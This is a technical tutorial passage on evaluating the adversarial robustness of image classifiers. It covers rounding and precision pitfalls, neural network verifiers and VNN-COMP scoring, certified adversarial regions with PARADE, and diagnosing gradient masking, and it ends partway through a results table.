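An attack usually works with continuous pixel values, but an 8-bit image can only store whole levels. Rounding therefore matters if the attacker has to upload a PNG file, but not if they can feed numbers directly into the network.

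Suppose an image has two pixels, at levels 100 and 180, and the radius is 0.031. Many papers use this value in place of 8/255, but it equals only 7.905 levels. Let d₁ and d₂ be the increases in the two pixels, in levels, and let the margin be

m = 0.156 − 0.01(d₁ + d₂).

The attack raises both pixels to the edge of the ball.

| Version of the point | Increase in each pixel | Inside the ball | Margin |
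|---|---|---|---|
| As the attack returned it | 7.905 levels | Yes | −0.0021 |
| Rounded to the nearest level | 8 levels | No | −0.004 |
| Rounded towards the original | 7 levels | Yes | 0.016 |

The unrounded point is a valid counterexample in the continuous box. Rounding it to the nearest level gives an image that is still misclassified but lies outside the ball, so a program that checked the distance only before rounding would wrongly accept it. Rounding towards the original keeps the image in the ball, but the network then classifies it correctly. Because the margin falls as either pixel rises, this second image has the smallest margin of any 8-bit image in the ball, so no 8-bit counterexample exists.

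With ε = 8/255, the image with both pixels raised by 8 levels would have been a counterexample. When the radius is a whole number of levels and the original is an 8-bit image, rounding a point in the box to the nearest level always keeps it in the box. The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 equals 76.5 levels, so rounding can move a point outside the box, as it can with 0.031.

Rounding usually changes the margin very little. Suppose each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image changes the margin by c per level. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most half a level, and the effects largely cancel, so the margin typically changes by about 16c. Moving every coordinate by 8 levels in the worst direction changes the margin by 24,576c. The counterexamples that rounding may undo are therefore those very close to the decision boundary, such as the ones FAB returns. Before rejecting such a point, the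 evaluator can round each coordinate in the direction that lowers the margin, if the box allows it. If no rounded version is a counterexample, the input is undecided for 8-bit images.

### Precision, ties and tiny margins

The fresh forward pass should use the network as deployed, with the same preprocessing and weights, and with training-only features such as dropout switched off. Numerical precision alone can change the result. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart, so if the true class scores 10.000 and a wrong class scores 10.003, both scores round to 10.000 and the misclassification becomes a tie.

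Even at the same precision, results can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Different processors and software libraries add a layer's terms in different orders. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another.

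Ties, where the true class and a wrong class share the highest score, need a rule because papers disagree about whether they count as robust. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) requires a positive margin for robustness, so a tie is a counterexample. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) requires only that no wrong class scores higher than the true one, so a tie counts as robust. Software often picks the tied class with the lowest index, so whether it predicts the true class depends on the order of the classes.

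A cautious evaluator confirms a counterexample only if its margin is below a small negative threshold, and lists points with margins between that threshold and zero separately. The threshold should be set relative to the scale of the scores, because the margin scales with them. The evaluator can also continue the attack from a borderline point to look for one with a lower margin.

### How verifiers use attacks

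An attack is much faster than a proof when a counterexample is easy to find, so many verifiers start with one:

1. Run a short attack, usually PGD, on the whole box. If it finds a confirmed counterexample, report it and stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, report that the network is robust there and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem into two parts and compute a bound for each, possibly running another attack as well.
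4. Continue splitting until the verifier finds a counterexample, proves every part or runs out of time.

The bound in line 2 comes from a simplified model of the network, called a relaxation, that allows every output the real network can produce and usually some that it can't. The simplest kind is interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues used for training. It gives each unit an interval that contains all its possible values. If the inputs of a linear layer with weights W and biases b have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

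midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit replaces any negative end of its interval with zero. The calculation takes about as long as two forward passes, but it ignores the connections between units, so the intervals can be much too wide.

A network with one input z between −1 and 1 shows what can go wrong. It has two ReLU units, a and b, where a is the larger of z and 0 and b is the larger of −z and 0. The margin is

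m = 1.5 − a − b.

Each unit can take values from 0 to 1, so the interval bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. That suggests a counterexample, but reaching −0.5 would require a = 1 and b = 1 together, so z would have to be both 1 and −1. In the real network a + b = |z|, which is at most 1, so the margin never falls below 0.5.

Such a result is called a spurious counterexample. Splitting the problem on the sign of z removes it here. If z is at least 0, then b = 0 and a is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. If z is at most 0, the same argument holds with a and b exchanged. Together, the bounds prove that the network is robust.

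This method of splitting and bounding is called branch-and-bound. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the verifier runs each suspected counterexample through the real network. If the network gives a wrong answer, the search stops. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem again. PGD and Frank-Wolfe evaluate the real network, so they don't produce the spurious counterexamples that arise when a relaxation allows an impossible combination of values. Their candidates can still fail the checks for numerical reasons or because of a programming mistake.

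A verifier can split either the input box or the states of the ReLU units. Halving a pixel's interval gives two smaller boxes, and PGD or Frank-Wolfe can search each of them with only the limits changed. Requiring a particular ReLU unit to be on usually gives a region with slanted sides. Clipping is then no longer a valid projection, and the corners of the box may lie outside the region.

When a counterexample exists, a verifier can find it sooner by searching subproblems in a better order. Fukuda and colleagues score each subproblem by how negative its bound is and how many splits produced it. A very negative bound suggests a serious violation, and a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be a product of the relaxation. In their small example, the two halves of the problem have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. Their method explores the second half first and finds a real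 counterexample there, which avoids two bound computations. Across 552 problems, it was up to 15.2 times faster than earlier verifiers on MNIST and up to 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. If no counterexample exists, the verifier still has to prove every subproblem, so a better order can't shorten the search in the same way.

The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much a simple attack contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, runs PGD, then computes two kinds of bound and never splits the problem. On the competition's main set of benchmarks, it found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN. It produced only 544 proofs, about 27% as many as the winner's 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so part of the difference in proofs may come from hardware.

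### The rules of VNN-COMP

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The network is in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and the specification is in the VNN-LIB language. The specification describes a counterexample, so for a robustness problem it lists the limits on each pixel and requires some wrong class to outscore the correct one. A verifier returns "sat" if it finds an input that satisfies the specification and "unsat" if it proves that none exists.

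| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct counterexample | 10 |
| Correct proof | 10 |
| Incorrect answer | −150 |
| Timeout, error or "unknown" | 0 |

One mistake cancels 15 correct answers. A tool that is right with probability q gains on average from answering only if

10q − 150(1 − q) > 0,

which requires q to be above 93.75%. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so when two tools disagree, the one that answered "sat" has to support its answer with a valid counterexample.

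Tools submit the input and the network's output at that input, in a format similar to VNN-LIB. The organisers discard the submitted output and compute their own, since some tools omitted it or gave values that didn't match. In 2026 they used fixed versions of the software and ran every check on a CPU. A counterexample is fully valid only if the input and the recomputed output satisfy the specification exactly.

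If the input is exact but the output misses its condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool receives full points, but the counterexample cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It avoids penalizing tools for small differences in arithmetic, but whether a point extremely close to the decision boundary counts as a counterexample may still depend on the software.

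The 2025 results show why the organisers changed the rule. That year they scored every tool twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Allowing the tolerance raised the total number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. Each affected tool lost as many accepted proofs as it gained incorrect results, so the tolerance turned 433 accepted proofs into errors. Some of those proofs may have been correct for the exact specification.

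SobolBox accounted for 382 of them, as its accepted proofs fell from 1,122 to 740 with the tolerance. It searches for violations by sampling and local optimisation, and can answer "unsat" if every output it has computed is safe. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. They rest on a failed search, so any counterexample that another tool finds can refute them.

### When attack and proof disagree

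An attack can miss a counterexample that exists, so a failed attack doesn't contradict a verifier that finds one. Gowal and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on an MNIST image of an eight at ε = 0.1, using 200 steps of PGD and ten random starts. The network looked robust, and it classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. But an exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a two.

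They therefore measured their networks with an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming, as Tjeng and colleagues had. The solver had ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a faster relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as attackable. This makes their figure for proved robustness a lower bound.

The opposite disagreement is more serious. If a verifier reports a proof and someone then confirms a counterexample in the same box, the proof doesn't hold for the network under test. Such conflicts are hard to find with ordinary benchmarks, because nobody knows the right answers to the difficult problems. In VNN-COMP 2023, for example, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of small vision transformers, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. The benchmark's designers had removed most images on which PGD with 1,000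 restarts succeeded, so few counterexamples remained to expose the error.

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on problems where a counterexample is known to exist. They generated random inputs with 10 to 75 coordinates and random labels, and for some inputs they planted a point near a random corner of the surrounding box. They then trained each network both to misclassify the planted points by a small margin and to resist PGD everywhere else in the boxes. For each input, training also used attack points from up to 300 recent passes through the data, because correcting the network on only the newest ones tended to undo earlier progress.

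The team planted 260 points in 26 networks and kept the 206 inputs where strong attacks found no counterexample. These attacks were AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or five million gradient steps per input. The result shows that PGD can fail even with 1,000 restarts when the misclassified region is small enough. On two networks that the team examined, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified point, although the radii were 0.5 and 0.2. Because the networks are artificial, the result doesn't show how often PGD misses counterexamples on ordinary classifiers.

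Splitting the input box helped to find some of these points. On the two networks with sigmoid units, α,β-CROWN found no counterexamples when it split the units' states, but found them for four of the 11 inputs when it split the input box. The average success rate per network was 65%, which overstates the result because one network had only one hidden point and the other had ten.

The benchmark also exposed false proofs in three verifiers. On one convolutional network, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs for all nine inputs with hidden counterexamples when they split the units' states. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of 30 such inputs on three other networks. A bug in a software library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to compute bounds caused their errors. The library handled average pooling, an operation that replaces small patches of values with their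 means, as if neighbouring patches never overlapped, but in these networks they did. The library's developers have fixed the bug.

Agreement between these two verifiers was therefore weak evidence, just as agreement between two similar attacks is. An evaluator who wants to check a proof with a second verifier should use one with different code for computing bounds.

VNN-COMP now includes problems from SoundnessBench. Another VNN-COMP test set consists of networks built from 100 logical formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, using a construction similar to the one used in the NP-hardness proofs. Because the answers are known in advance, this set can detect both false proofs and missed counterexamples.

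A proof can also fail without a programming error. Most verification algorithms model a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. If the verifier proves a margin of 10⁻⁷ and rounding can change the scores by 10⁻⁶, the deployed network may misclassify a point in the box. Le and Cao cite work by Jia and Rinard that finds counterexamples to incorrect robustness claims. They also cite a benchmark for floating-point errors by Manino and colleagues, on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were wrong.

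To find the cause of a conflict between a counterexample and a proof, the evaluator can recompute the counterexample's margin in 64-bit arithmetic. If the margin is clearly negative, there is probably a bug in the verifier or in the conversion of the network into the verifier's format. If the sign depends on the precision, the proof may be correct for the idealised network but not for the deployed one. A verifier that accounts for rounding avoids this problem, and PyRAT's developers say that PyRAT does so on CPUs. The evaluator can also require the proved margin to be larger than the rounding error.

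### Bracketing robust accuracy

Attacks and proofs give limits on opposite sides of robust accuracy. On the same set of inputs,

share proved robust ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share that survives attack.

Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 40% of the inputs, and 58% survive every attack. The network fails on the other 42%, either on the original image or at a confirmed counterexample. The 18% that survive but aren't proved robust are undecided. They could all be robust or all have counterexamples, so the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 58%, and the midpoint, 49%, has no special status. More attacks can lower the upper limit, and more time for the verifier can raise the lower one.

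Running the attacks first also saves time, since the verifier needs to examine only the 58% that survive. The savings can be large because verification can be slow, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, on which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. For one network, it timed out on 1,433 images, and those runs alone would take more than 16 days if run one after another.

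The next table shows their results as brackets, assuming that the verifier found a counterexample for every image that it neither proved robust nor timed out on. All values are percentages of the test images. The wide networks have larger layers.

| Dataset and radius | Network | No attack | Proved robust | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
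| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81 to 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35 to 32.36 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the narrower network has 5.76 points more proved robustness, but the wide one could still be more robust and just harder to verify. The brackets overlap in all three pairs, so these results don't show which network in any pair is more robust.

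Two networks can be ranked if their brackets don't overlap. Gowal and colleagues proved that their best network is robust on at least 91.95% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. Attacks have lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.21% at the same radius. If the proofs are correct, the first network is more robust on this test set, even though neither network's exact robust accuracy is known.

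The verifier's lower limit on robust accuracy and the attack's upper limit must come from the same inputs. Evaluators often run a verifier on only 100 or so images and attacks on thousands. The share proved robust on the small sample can then, by chance, exceed the share that survives attack on the large one. On a single set of inputs, that can happen only if a proof or a supposed counterexample is wrong, so the evaluator should check that no input has both.

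If the images must be 8-bit, the lower limit remains valid because a proof for the continuous box covers every 8-bit image inside it. However, a counterexample may no longer be valid after rounding, as in the two-pixel example, so the evaluator has to recheck each one before using the upper limit. If 3 of the 42 failures in every 100 inputs depended on counterexamples that were invalid after rounding, the bracket for 8-bit images would be 40% to 61%, with 21% undecided.

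## Building a certified region from many attack outputs

Once an evaluator has confirmed one counterexample for an input, finding more in the same box doesn't change robust accuracy. But a single counterexample may lie so close to the decision boundary that rounding or sensor noise makes the classification correct again. It also doesn't show how much of the box the network gets wrong. To learn that, an evaluator needs a region in which the network misclassifies every image.

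Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples*, developed a way to build such regions from thousands of attack outputs. The version published in 2022 calls the method PARADE. It works on one image and one wrong class t at a time:

1. Run attacks until they have produced many images that the network assigns to class t.
2. Fit the smallest box around those images, using the lowest and highest value of each pixel.
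3. Ask a verifier to prove that the network assigns every image in the box to t.
4. If the proof fails, shrink the box and try again.

The first box lies inside the feasible box because every attack output does and each pixel has its own interval. Later boxes only get smaller, so they stay inside it too.

Dimitrov and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system could flag any image that falls in a certified region. They also argue that images from large regions are more likely to survive changes in lighting or camera noise. In a related test, they used the middle of each region to attack a classifier with randomised smoothing, which votes over noisy copies of the image. The attacks used Euclidean distance. The average individual attack was 16% to 48% as strong as the middle of a PARADE region, depending on the network. But they tested every method at the noise level where PARADE did best,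 so the comparison favours PARADE.

### Why the first box can contain correctly classified images

Suppose an image has two black pixels and the radius is 8 levels, so each pixel can rise by 0 to 8 levels. Let d₁ and d₂ be the rises. There are only two classes, and the wrong class leads the true one by

A = 1 + 0.75d₂ − 2 · max(0, 5 − d₁).

The network misclassifies the image if A is positive. An attack returns the points (2, 8) and (8, 0), and A is 1 at both. The smallest box around them lets d₁ range from 2 to 8 and d₂ from 0 to 8, which gives 7 × 9 = 63 images with whole pixel levels. One of them is (2, 0), which combines d₁ from the first point with d₂ from the second. A is −5 there, so the network classifies that image correctly. In total, the network classifies 14 of the 63 images correctly and misclassifies the other 49.

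Testing random images from the box would reveal the problem in this example, but it can fail on real networks. Dimitrov and colleagues built 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared MNIST digits using sampling alone. On average, 95.5% of the samples from a region were adversarial. They then sampled a smaller box in the corner nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long. Fewer than half of these samples were adversarial in 14 of the 24 regions, and none were in nine regions. With three parameters, this corner is only 0.1% of the region's volume, so random samples rarely land in it, and with hundreds of pixels they would practically never do so.

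### The shrinking step

The verifier computes a linear function that is never higher than the wrong class's lead anywhere in the current box:

L(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b.

With more than two classes, t must beat each of the others, and the verifier computes a bound for each. For a single rival class, the shrinking step uses these quantities:

- lⱼ and uⱼ are the lower and upper limits of pixel j in the current box.
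- e is the lowest value of L in the box. If e is positive, the proof is complete.
- c is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, chosen by the evaluator.
- p = −c · e is the shortfall that the evaluator will still accept after shrinking.

Finding e is easy because L is linear. Where aⱼ is positive, the lowest value of L uses lⱼ, and where aⱼ is negative it uses uⱼ. The new limits must therefore satisfy

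(sum of aⱼlⱼ where aⱼ > 0) + (sum of aⱼuⱼ where aⱼ < 0) + b ≥ −p.

Solving a linear program gives the limits that maximise the total width, the sum of all uⱼ − lⱼ, subject to this condition and to the new box staying inside the old one. The verifier then computes a new bound for the smaller box.

Setting c = 0 removes the whole shortfall at once, but it usually cuts away too much, because the verifier's bound is looser on a large box and can be negative where the network is wrong. A larger c makes a smaller cut, and the verifier can then be run again on the reduced box, where its bound is tighter.

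In the two-pixel example, the verifier replaces max(0, 5 − d₁) with the straight line 4 − 0.5d₁, which is never lower when d₁ is between 2 and 8. This gives

L = d₁ + 0.75d₂ − 7,

with a lowest value of −5 at (2, 0). If c = 0.4, the accepted shortfall is 2, so the lowest value has to rise by 3. Raising the lower limit of the first pixel by one level adds 1 to L, while raising that of the second adds only 0.75. The linear program therefore takes the whole cut from the first pixel, whose range becomes 5 to 8. In the new box, max(0, 5 − d₁) is always zero. The verifier no longer needs to approximate it, and A is at least 1 everywhere, so the proof succeeds.

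The table compares this result with c = 0 and with uniform shrinking, the baseline in the PARADE experiments. Here uniform shrinking pulls all the sides towards the centre by the same proportion until the proof succeeds.

| Box | First pixel rises by | Second pixel rises by | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box, not certified | 2 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 63 |
| Uniform shrinking | 4 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 9 |
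| PARADE, c = 0 | 7 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 18 |
| PARADE, c = 0.4 | 5 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 36 |

Uniform shrinking makes the region smaller than necessary because it also moves the upper limits. PARADE moves only the limits that affect the lowest value of L.

Even the best box leaves out 13 of the 49 misclassified images. A region with one slanted side, 2d₁ + 0.75d₂ > 9, would contain them all. PARADE can build regions with slanted sides in an optional further stage. This stage starts again from the first box and adds linear limits until the verifier succeeds, shifting each limit so it never cuts into the certified box.

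The number of images in a region depends on the product of the pixels' ranges, so the region with the greatest total width may not contain the most images. Cutting one pixel from 11 possible values to 1 divides the number of images by 11. Taking the same total width from two pixels, leaving each with 6 of its 11 values, divides it by only about 3.4. The linear program makes the first cut whenever that pixel has the steeper slope. For geometric changes, which involve only three or four parameters, Dimitrov and colleagues instead maximise the sum of the logarithms of the widths, and therefore the volume. That problem isn't linear, so they solve it with PGD.

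In one of these geometric experiments, the team ran PARADE on 46 regions with different values of c. A larger c makes the cut more cautious, which took longer but certified more regions. PARADE certified 25 regions with c = 0.45 (an average of 264 seconds each), 42 with c = 0.65 (441 seconds), and 44 with c = 0.85 (871 seconds).

Dimitrov and colleagues also prove that each round reduces the shortfall to at most c times its previous value, provided the verifier's new bound on the smaller box is at least as good as its old one. In the L-infinity experiments, c started at 0.99 and fell by 1% each round. If the first cut uses 0.99, the theorem guarantees that at most 58% of the original shortfall remains after 10 rounds, 12% after 20 and 0.9% after 30. The guarantee alone never brings the shortfall to zero, so PARADE sets p to zero once p falls below a small threshold.

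### Sampling widely enough

PARADE can't recover anything that the first box misses. This box may leave out part of the true adversarial region, depending on how well the attack works (Dimitrov, 2022, *Generating provably robust adversarial examples*).

Clustered attack outputs make this worse. In the two-pixel example, A always rises with d₂, so a long PGD run ends with d₂ = 8 from any starting point. A box around the final points allows no variation in the second pixel and contains at most a few images. The verifier would certify it immediately, but the proof would not show that most of the misclassified images lie outside the box.

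A second attack that breaks no new inputs leaves measured robust accuracy unchanged, but it can still help build the region if it reaches other parts of the same L-infinity ball. The first box depends only on the lowest and highest value of each pixel, so one unusual point can widen it. If every PGD run pushes a pixel to the same edge of the ball, a single Frank-Wolfe point that leaves the pixel halfway between its original value and that edge widens its range from zero to half the radius.

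There is some reason to expect Frank-Wolfe to supply such points. Chen and colleagues noted that PGD's images tend to end up near the edge of the ball, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that Frank-Wolfe changes are shorter on networks without adversarial training. Four of the five networks in the L-infinity experiments were trained without it. In the two-pixel example, ten Frank-Wolfe steps with γ = 0.1 from the original image raise the second pixel by only 5.2 levels, and the network already misclassifies the result.

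Dimitrov and colleagues used 2,500 adversarial examples from Frank-Wolfe and 2,500 from PGD. The PGD runs began with five iterations of output-diversified initialisation. The paper gives step sizes of "0.1ε and 0.01ε, respectively". The word order suggests 0.1ε for Frank-Wolfe and 0.01ε for PGD, but the sentence is ambiguous, so the pairing is worth checking in the code before repeating the experiment.

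A Frank-Wolfe step of 0.1ε is also ambiguous, because γ is a fraction, not a distance. It could mean γ = 0.1, which moves each pixel by 0.1ε on the first step from the original image. Taken literally, it would mean γ = 0.012 at a radius of 0.12, and covering 95% of the distance to the edge would take 249 steps instead of 29.

The paper's appendices vary c but not the mix of attacks, so its results don't show whether Frank-Wolfe helped. An evaluator could find out by building the first box from 5,000 PGD points, then from 5,000 Frank-Wolfe points, then from 2,500 of each, and comparing the resulting certified regions. Comparing only the first boxes would not be enough, because a wider box can be harder to certify.

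On two of the MNIST networks, the verifier's shortfall on the first boxes exceeded 1,000 and PARADE failed to converge. Dimitrov and colleagues suspect that the networks' depth and width made the verifier's approximations very imprecise. They had to shrink the boxes uniformly until the shortfall fell below 100 before they could use PARADE.

Random images can't replace the attacks in step 1. Dimitrov and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the adversarial region is a cube of side σ inside a cube of side 1. A uniformly random point in the larger cube lands in the smaller one with probability σⁿ, where n is the number of pixels. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and σ = 0.5, that is about 1 in 10²³⁶.

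### Results for L-infinity changes

The team tested five networks on the first 100 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, leaving out those the network already misclassified. Each region in the table corresponds to an image and a wrong class for which the attacks succeeded. A method counted as successful only if it certified a region with more than 1,000 images. The last two columns give the median number of images per region.

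| Network | Radius | Regions | Certified, uniform shrinking | Certified, PARADE | Images, uniform shrinking | Images, PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.045 | 53 | 41 | 53 | 10²⁴ | 10¹²¹ |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 10³³⁹ | 10⁴⁹⁴ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 10⁹ | 10¹³⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.006 | 44 | 28 | 44 | 10³⁶⁰ | 10⁴⁸⁶ |
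| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 36 | 26 | 36 | 10³⁸⁰ | 10⁵⁷³ |

In total, PARADE certified 193 of the 194 regions and uniform shrinking certified 141. PARADE's only failure occurred in sampling because the first box contained fewer than 1,000 images.

The team also adapted a method by Liu, Tomioka and Cevher and compared it with PARADE on another fully connected MNIST network. Both methods started from the same first boxes and took about the same time. PARADE certified all 84 regions, which contained a median of 10¹⁸⁴ images, while the other method certified 76, with a median of 10⁴⁶.

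A certified region can contain 10⁵⁷³ images and still be a tiny fraction of the ball. A radius of 0.008 is just over two pixel levels, so a typical coordinate can take five whole-number values, and the ball around a CIFAR-10 image contains up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images. If the count refers to whole pixel levels, 10⁵⁷³ images correspond to an average of only about 1.5 values per coordinate. The region's size therefore gives little indication of how common misclassified images are in the ball.

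Regions with slanted sides were larger than boxes but took longer to compute. According to Dimitrov, the average time ranged from 74 to 880 seconds for a box and from 141 to 5,636 seconds for a slanted region, depending on the network. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the slanted regions contained between 10⁵⁷³ and 10⁶⁵⁴ images. These figures are lower and upper bounds because counting the images exactly is too hard.

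The proofs for all of these regions depend on the verifier being correct. An evaluator can look for mistakes by running PGD inside the finished box with the attack loss reversed to search for an image the network classifies correctly, since one such image would refute the proof.

The experiments used small networks, the largest with about 62,000 units, and Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers don't yet scale to ImageNet. They chose radii at which attacks sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. On CIFAR-10, these radii are at most about a quarter of the usual 8/255. Across the five networks, the attacks succeeded on 109 of the 414 correctly classified images. PARADE's high success rate applies only to those 109, because it needs counterexamples to start from and the attacks found none for the other 305.

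## Recognising a search that has failed

A common reason attacks miss counterexamples is gradient masking, in which misclassified points exist but the model's gradients don't help an attack find them. PGD and Frank-Wolfe then stall or move around the box without finding one, and accuracy under attack stays high. An evaluator can't distinguish a masked network from a robust one by this accuracy alone, so they also have to test the search itself.

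### How gradients become useless

The simplest cause of masking is a non-differentiable step. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. One pixel has the value 0.52, the radius is 0.1, and the margin is

m = 0.15 − 2(r − 0.5),

where r is the rounded value. A tiny change to the pixel leaves r at 0.5, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD doesn't move. But at 0.56 the pixel rounds to 0.6, and the margin is −0.05.

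Athalye and colleagues handle such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to compute the loss, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. Rounding changes the pixel very little here, so the attacker can treat r as equal to the pixel value. The margin then has a slope of −2, and one step of size 0.04 moves the pixel to 0.56, where the real network is wrong.

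Random layers mask gradients differently, by changing them from one step to the next, and averaging over several draws can correct this.

Gradients can also vanish or explode. Some defences pass an image through many stages before classifying it, and the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the stages. Over 50 stages, a slope of 0.1 in each gives a product of 10⁻⁵⁰, which a 32-bit float stores as zero, while a slope of 10 in each gives 10⁵⁰, which is too large for it to hold. A saturated softmax also makes the gradient vanish.

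A rough loss surface can mislead an attack even if every gradient is exact and of normal size. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel value z as

L(z) = z + 0.02 · sin(500z).

The loss rises steadily apart from ripples of height 0.02, but its slope, 1 + 10 · cos(500z), is negative at about 47% of positions. At those positions a sign step moves the pixel the wrong way.

### Attacks designed for one defence

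Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that were claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training.

After that result, inventors of new defences began testing them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Many of these tests were still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. They designed separate attacks for each defence, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

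One of the thirteen defences was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest activations in each layer. A slight change to the image can push one unit out of the top k and bring another in, which makes the class scores jump. The gradient is correct between jumps, but it describes how the scores change only within a tiny region of the box.

An attacker can recover the overall trend by comparing losses at points further apart. In the ripple example, the losses 0.05 above and 0.05 below the current value give an estimated slope between 0.6 and 1.4 everywhere, so its sign is always right. For a whole image, the attacker draws random directions u₁, u₂, …, uₘ and computes

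g ≈ average over i of uᵢ · (L(x′ + σuᵢ) − L(x′ − σuᵢ)) / 2σ,

where σ sets how far apart the points are. PGD then follows the signs of g as usual. Each estimate takes 2m forward passes, and an image with thousands of pixels needs a large m.

Tramèr and colleagues used smoothed gradient estimates of this kind to reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence to below 1%. Croce and Hein's results for the same defence had already suggested that the gradient-based attacks were failing, because Square Attack was stronger than all of them, although it still left accuracy far too high.

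### Tests that compare radii and attacks

Most diagnostic tests check for a result that a thorough search could not produce.

| Test | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Increase ε | Accuracy falls or stays level | The search of the larger box missed points that the smaller search found |
| Increase the number of steps | Accuracy falls, then levels off | If it rises, the code may not be saving the best point; if it keeps falling, the attack needs more steps |
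| Set ε very high | Accuracy comes close to zero | The gradients are uninformative, or the steps are too small to cross the box |
| Run a gradient-free attack | It breaks few or no further inputs | The gradients are misleading |
| Transfer points from another network | They do less damage than the white-box attack | The gradients are misleading |
| Try random noise, or a single step | Each is weaker than PGD | The gradients or the PGD settings are at fault |
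| Plot the attack loss | It rises, then levels off | A flat line suggests zero gradients, and a line that is still rising suggests too few steps |
| Compare the returned point with the whole run | It has the lowest margin of the run | The code returns the last point instead of the best |

If measured robust accuracy rises with ε, the search has failed. Each box contains all the smaller ones, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the radius. The step size has to grow in proportion to ε, or the attack may not reach the edge of the larger box.

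Adding steps also can't raise accuracy if PGD keeps the same start and step size and saves its lowest-margin point, because a run of 100 steps includes the run of 50. Accuracy can rise slightly with Auto-PGD, which schedules its checks according to the total number of steps, so a longer run takes a different path.

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy is at most 10% at ε = 0.5, because every image can be changed to the same uniform grey, which the network assigns to only one class. At ε = 1, it is zero unless the network always predicts the same class.

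The gradient-free and transfer tests compare the white-box attack with attacks that use less information about the model. A white-box attacker could use either method too, so the white-box attack is making poor use of its access to the model if one of them succeeds on many more inputs. Success on only a few more inputs is weaker evidence, since any search can miss some adversarial examples.

The transfer test can be decisive, as a recent case shows. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network samples a class, a correct choice earns a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded choices more likely. They attacked the networks with 250 steps of PGD in a Euclidean ball of radius 7. On CIFAR-10, a small network kept 5.00% accuracy when trained in the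 ordinary way and 55.77% when trained by reinforcement learning.

They also attacked each network with examples made on the others. The table compares each network's accuracy on examples made using its own gradients with its accuracy on the most damaging examples from another network.

| Training | Own examples | Most damaging transferred examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.81% | 7.18% |
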